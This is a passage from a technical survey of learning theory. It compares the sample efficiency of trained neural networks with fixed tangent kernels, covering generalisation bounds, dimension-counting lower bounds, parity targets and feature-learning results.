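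Chen and colleagues estimated the bound for a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1 and 7. Their complexity estimate was 0.026, whereas the leading term of Cao and Gu's bound was 1.44 without its constants. Neither number is a complete bound. The limit on the generalisation gap is twice the complexity estimate plus a sampling term, which is 0.15 at 99% confidence. This gives a limit of about 0.21, which is still far from vacuous.

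A larger weakness is that nobody can take the maximum over all possible training sets. Chen and colleagues took it over at most 100 retrained networks, so their result is an estimate, not a guarantee. A statistical extrapolation to the true maximum raised the estimate from 0.026 to 0.08. For a smaller network, estimating the bound from 20 training sets took 500 seconds, while training the network once took 0.29 seconds. Anyone with that much extra data could also set some aside for testing. With 1,000 test images, the true loss is within 0.05 of the measured loss at 99% confidence.

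In 2025 Chen and colleagues removed the need for extra training sets. They prove that replacing one of the n examples changes the trained weights by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the kernels from different samples are close together and the Δᵢⱼ terms are small. The main term of the new bound is

Γ = (2/n) · √(drop in average training loss) · √( Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(w(t), zᵢ)‖² dt ).

Every quantity in Γ comes from a single training run. The first square root corresponds to the function's norm. It never exceeds 1 because the loss lies between 0 and 1, whereas a fixed kernel's label norm can grow with the sample size. The second square root corresponds to the trace of the kernel matrix. It stays small if training quickly brings the gradients close to zero, and it grows when the labels are hard to fit.

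The complete bound has a second term that grows with the training time T. For ordinary networks, whose loss is not convex, this term is at most of order √(T/n). If T is proportional to n, the term stays constant as the sample grows, and a large constant makes the bound vacuous. The version for stochastic gradient descent has an extra term of order T/√n, up to logarithms. Chen and colleagues found that Γ followed the generalisation gap of a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10, which supports Γ as an indicator but not the complete bound. The theorem also assumes that the gradient of the loss changes smoothly with the weights, which is not true of ReLU networks.

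Γ cannot replace the norm of the target function because computing it requires a training run. One cannot use it to compare two labellings before training, as one can with the label norm, or to derive a sample size without further assumptions about how training will go. Γ is most useful when labelled data are scarce, because one can train on all of them and still estimate the gap or decide when to stop.

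Partial training can be enough to choose an architecture. In the 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues sampled 100 convolutional architectures, trained each for two epochs, and picked the one with the lowest sum of training loss and a simplified complexity term. After full training, the chosen networks averaged 93.79% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.76% on CIFAR-100. Chen, Gong and Wang's method, which ranks untrained networks partly by the eigenvalues of the NTK matrix, averaged 93.08% and 70.37%. The best architectures available reached 94.37% and 73.51%. Scoring one architecture took 0.036 GPU hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.83 to train it fully.

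## When do trained networks learn from fewer samples than the kernel?

In most experiments on images, a trained network ends with a lower error than its fixed tangent kernel, but this does not show whether some other fixed kernel would do as well as the network. For certain families of targets, a short argument about dimensions proves that no fixed kernel can learn them from few samples. Theorems establish whether gradient descent on a network does better for only some of these families.

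### A limit for every fixed kernel

Every method in the kernel regime, whether it interpolates, uses a ridge penalty or stops early, returns a function of the form Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ). The labels affect the coefficients αᵢ but not the n functions k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ). The predictor therefore lies in a space of at most n dimensions that depends only on the kernel and the inputs.

Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, derives a limit on accuracy from this fact. Take M possible targets φ₁, …, φ_M that are orthonormal, meaning that each has a mean square of 1 and the average product of any two is zero. Let u₁, …, uₙ be an orthonormal basis of the space of predictors. The best predictor for φⱼ is its projection onto the space, which has a squared error of 1 − Σᵢ⟨uᵢ, φⱼ⟩², where ⟨u, φ⟩ is the average of u(x)φ(x). Now add up the subtracted terms over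 all M targets. Each uᵢ contributes at most 1, because the squared components of a unit vector along orthonormal directions cannot add up to more than 1. The total is at most n, so

average squared error over the M targets ≥ 1 − n/M.

Reaching an average error of ε therefore takes at least (1 − ε)M samples. This limit holds even for a kernel designed for this family of targets, and even if the learner chooses its inputs, provided it does so before seeing any labels. Like the norm bound, it does not hold for a kernel taken from a trained network, because that kernel depends on the labels.

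These targets also have large RKHS norms. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used earlier, a target with a mean square of 1 has a squared norm of at least 1 divided by its alignment with the kernel. The alignments of orthonormal targets add up to at most the average of k(x, x), which is 1/2 for H∞. The average alignment is then at most 1/(2M), so at least half the targets have an alignment of 1/M or less and a squared norm of at least M. Their norm bound ‖g‖√(2/n) stays above 1 until n exceeds 2M. The norm therefore correctly indicates that the kernel needs a number of samples at least proportional to M.

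### Parities of four bits

Suppose each input is a list of 50 random signs and the target is the product of four of them. Such a product is called a parity because it depends only on whether the number of minus signs among the four is even or odd. There are 230,300 ways to choose the four positions, and the resulting parities are orthonormal. With 100,000 samples, the squared error of any fixed kernel, averaged over these parities, is at least 1 − 100,000/230,300, or about 0.57, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

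The average could still include a few targets that are easy to learn. For example, the kernel φ(x)φ(x′) learns the parity φ from a single sample but cannot learn any other parity. The NTK of a fully connected network cannot learn one four-bit parity more easily than another. On these inputs it depends only on x·x′, so reordering the coordinates changes neither the kernel nor the distribution of inputs. Reordering can turn any four-bit parity into any other, so the expected error of the best predictor is the same for all of them, and the limit of 0.57 holds for each one.

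On the sphere, the corresponding argument uses rotations instead of reorderings. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) proves a version for a single harmonic of degree k that varies along one direction. With fewer than about dᵏ samples, the kernel's error stays above a constant with probability at least 1/2. The full condition divides dᵏ by a factor so large that, for k = 4, the theorem covers even one sample only when the input has several million dimensions. The counting argument, by contrast, has no hidden constants. For more general kernels, *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) proves that, in high dimension, no kernel method does better than trivial prediction on a target's components beyond a certain number of leading eigenfunctions.

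The norm bound is much more pessimistic than the counting argument. If we scale the inputs to length 1, the power series of H∞ gives a four-bit parity a squared norm of about 8.5 million, so the bound ‖g‖√(2/n) falls below 1 only after 17 million samples. The average-case theory predicts that the kernel starts to learn such targets at about d⁴/4!, or 260,000 samples.

Far fewer samples are enough to identify the parity. Each wrong parity matches the label of a random example half the time, so checking all 230,300 parities against 25 examples identifies the right one with probability above 99%. The kernel needs so many samples because it does not use the fact that the target is a single parity. If the target could be any weighted sum of the 230,300 parities, no method could determine all the weights from fewer than 230,300 exact labels.

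### Small networks that training may not find

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares the NTK with a network trained with a weight penalty. In its classification problem, the first two coordinates are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for label +1 and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for label −1, and the other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. Four ReLU neurons can compute the label as |x₁| − |x₂|. The kernel method must instead find the quadratic function x₁² − x₂² among about d²/2 products of two coordinates.

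"Regularization Matters" (Wei et al., 2019) proves that, for a particular distribution of d-dimensional inputs, every predictor built from the NTK has an error rate above a fixed constant when trained on fewer than order d² samples. On the same distribution, the network that minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a tiny penalty on the squared weights has an error rate of at most order √(d/n) with n samples, so a number of samples proportional to d is enough. The paper proves the kernel's failure directly because a small margin would only show that the upper bound on the kernel's error is large, and that bound might be loose.

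The result for the network applies to the global minimum of the penalised loss, which training may not reach. Wei, Lee and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches it in a polynomial number of steps, but only for infinitely wide networks with a differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU. The path-norm result of Liu and colleagues has a similar limitation.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, show that training can fail to find a network with small weights even when one exists. Their target functions were polynomials of degree 6 in six of the d input coordinates. Two-layer networks with small weights can compute these polynomials, and a number of samples proportional to d would be enough if training found such networks. With d = 40 and 5,000 samples, they searched over network sizes, learning rates and weight decay,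 but SGD from random weights never found a network with a norm close to that of the one they built by hand.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, consider targets that depend on only d₀ of the d input directions. They let the inputs vary more along these directions than along the others, with r² times the variance. For large d, the number that matters for the kernel is the effective dimension,

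d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

When the sample size is between the ℓ-th and (ℓ + 1)-th powers of d_eff, kernel ridge regression learns only the part of the target of degree up to ℓ. For example, if d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and the target has degree 4, the kernel needs about 10¹² samples when the variance is the same in all directions. When the variance is 64 times as large in the relevant directions, d_eff falls to 16 and the kernel needs about 65,000 samples.

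For networks, Ghorbani and colleagues prove only that the best network of a given width approximates the target equally well whatever the value of r. The theorem does not cover how many samples training needs. In their experiments with these dimensions, trained networks of 4,096 neurons had much lower test errors than the NTK. The networks' error also rose as the variances became more equal, though less quickly than the kernel's. They do not explain this.

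### What gradient descent finds

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) prove in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* that a finite-width two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent needs on the order of d²r + d·rᵖ samples to learn a polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions, while the kernel needs on the order of dᵖ. The inputs are Gaussian with dimension d, and the labels may be noisy. With d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, the network's formula gives 21,600 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the kernel must handle more than four million distinct terms of degree 4.

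Their algorithm is a simplified form of ordinary training:

1. Subtract the best linear fit from the labels.
2. Take one very large gradient step on the hidden weights, with enough weight decay to erase their starting values.
3. Draw new random biases and train only the output weights.

The network learns features in the large step. To leading order, this step replaces each neuron's weight vector w by a multiple of Hw, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. The target does not change along the irrelevant directions, so Hw has no component along them. The sample count contains d² because H has d² entries. After this step, the output weights only have to fit a function of r variables.

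The network can then learn a different polynomial in the same directions from about rᵖ samples, regardless of the input dimension. In the example, that is about 16 samples, again ignoring constants.

The proof requires H to have rank r, so that the step finds all the relevant directions. This condition fails for the target z⁴ − 6z² + 3, where z is the input's component along one direction, because its second derivative, 12z² − 12, averages to zero. For targets of this kind, Damian and colleagues prove a lower bound for algorithms that learn only from approximate averages of the label times a function of the input. Treating gradient descent as such an algorithm suggests that it needs at least about d^(p/2) samples, though they stress that this argument is heuristic. A four-bit parity also has H = 0, so it fails the rank condition and their theorem does not apply to it.

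Allen-Zhu and Li prove a different result about SGD, for a three-layer network with a skip connection. Their targets have the form F(x) + αG(F(x)), with F simple, G more complicated, and α < 1 to keep the complicated part small. The first hidden layer learns an approximation of F, and the next layer learns G from that approximation. Reaching a squared error of δ takes on the order of C²/δ² samples, where C measures the complexity of F alone. If F is linear and G is a polynomial of degree k, the network reaches an error of about α⁴ with order d/α⁸ samples, while a kernel needs at least order dᵏ samples to get below α².

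For α = 0.1, the network's sample count is 10⁸·d, so with k = 4 it is smaller than d⁴ only if d is above about 460. The network's guarantee also covers errors only down to about α⁴, because the first layer learns F only to within about α. A follow-up, *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), proves that training the layers together can correct this error. For targets built from many layers, the network reaches an error of d⁻¹⁰⁰ from a polynomial number of samples. Any kernel method needs a number of samples that grows faster than any power of d to reach even an error of d^(−0.01).

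### Parities and smooth waves in one comparison

Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, argue that trained networks need fewer samples than the kernel when the target function oscillates rapidly but a small network can compute it. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 neurons on parities and ran ridge regression with the NTK of a four-layer network on the same data. The table gives the squared errors of both methods and the limit 1 − n/M, which holds however the kernel is fitted.

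| Input bits | Parity bits | Samples | Kernel's error | Lowest error the kernel could have | Network's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The reported difference of four to six orders of magnitude describes the best results with 30 bits. With 50 bits, the network's error was 180 times smaller than the kernel's for three-bit parities and 16 times smaller for four-bit ones. In every row but one, better tuning of the kernel could not have closed the gap, because the lower limit on its error is at least 11 times the network's error. The limit does not apply in the remaining row, where the sample is larger than the number of parities.

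The result was different for smooth targets, the waves cos θ to cos 5θ on a circle, which both methods learned quickly. With 50 samples of the slowest wave, the network's error was about a fourteenth of the kernel's. With 5,000 samples, the kernel did better, with an error of around 10⁻¹¹ compared with around 10⁻⁷ for the network.

Ganguli and Constantinescu also claim an exponential gap on a sawtooth wave with 2^(L−1) peaks, which a network of L layers with two neurons each can compute. They say the kernel needs at least 4ᴸ samples, while the best possible method needs at most about L⁴. But their proof takes a lower bound for the hardest function of a given RKHS norm and applies it to the sawtooth, which need not be the hardest. Kernel regression learns roughly the n leading eigenfunctions, and about 2ᴸ of these have frequencies up to the sawtooth's, so 2ᴸ samples seems a more likely requirement.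 At L = 12 that is 4,096 samples, which is less than L⁴ = 20,736.

Gradient descent also fails to learn the sawtooth. From five layers upwards, every network in the experiments got stuck at the error of a constant prediction, whatever the architecture or optimiser.

### A separation for every input distribution

The kernel's failure in all these results depends on a particular distribution of inputs. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, asks whether learned features still have an advantage when the algorithm must succeed on every distribution. Each input has m blocks of m² bits. A target is true if, in at least one block, the bits it specifies have the values it specifies. An earlier result shows that a linear classifier on a fixed list of features needs at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c > 0, to represent every such target.

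Barzilai proves that a two-layer ReLU network learns these targets under any input distribution, reaching an error rate of ε in time at most exp(O(m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε))). Training first takes one step on the hidden layer, using only the signs of the gradients and adding random noise to the biases. It then runs SGD on the output weights. After the first step, some neurons roughly count the bits that violate a block's condition.

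The advantage holds only for very large m. With all constants set to 1, m^(2/3)·log²m is smaller than m only when m exceeds about 24 million. The theorem also compares the network's running time with a number of features, rather than comparing two sample sizes, and it requires the fixed features to represent every target exactly while allowing the network an error of ε.

Allen-Zhu and Li's network guarantee holds for any input distribution, and they use particular distributions only to show that kernels fail. Barzilai's description of all earlier guarantees of this kind as specific to one input distribution is therefore too strong. However, Allen-Zhu and Li's guarantee has an error floor, while Barzilai's holds for any ε.

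### When the kernel keeps up

When the target has no special structure, a kernel needs about as few samples as any other method. An arbitrary polynomial of degree p in d variables has on the order of dᵖ coefficients, so any method needs about that many samples to learn it, as Damian and colleagues point out. The network in their theorem needs fewer because they assume the target depends on only r directions of the input.

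The kernel also does well if the inputs vary mostly along the relevant directions, because d_eff is then close to d₀. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that this is why kernels do well on some image datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, the kernels were about as accurate as a two-layer network, but their accuracy fell much faster than the network's when the researchers added noise to the fine detail of the images.

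Another option is to let the kernel learn features from the labels, as the Recursive Feature Machine does by finding the directions that matter. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) compared this method with one-hidden-layer networks on clustered data, where each cluster had its own relevant direction. With one or two clusters, the Recursive Feature Machine did about as well as the networks and much better than a fixed Laplace kernel. As the number of clusters grew, its advantage over the fixed kernel shrank, while the networks outperformed both.

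The networks did better because many of their neurons each specialised in a single cluster, whereas the adaptive kernel uses one set of directions for all inputs. In a simplified setting, Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that methods with a single set of directions need more samples than any polynomial in the number of clusters, while a network can learn from polynomially many.

A fixed feature map can also do better on tasks that the model has seen before. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, study in-context learning, in which a pretrained model infers a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. One model applies a fixed nonlinear map to the inputs before a single attention layer, and the other learns a nonlinear function after the attention layer. Each target depends on one direction. The fixed map needs on the order of dᵏ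 examples in the input to recover the target's degree-k part, while the learned function needs only on the order of d for all degrees at once. But when pretraining used a small pool of tasks and enough data, the fixed map could have the lower error on tasks from that pool.
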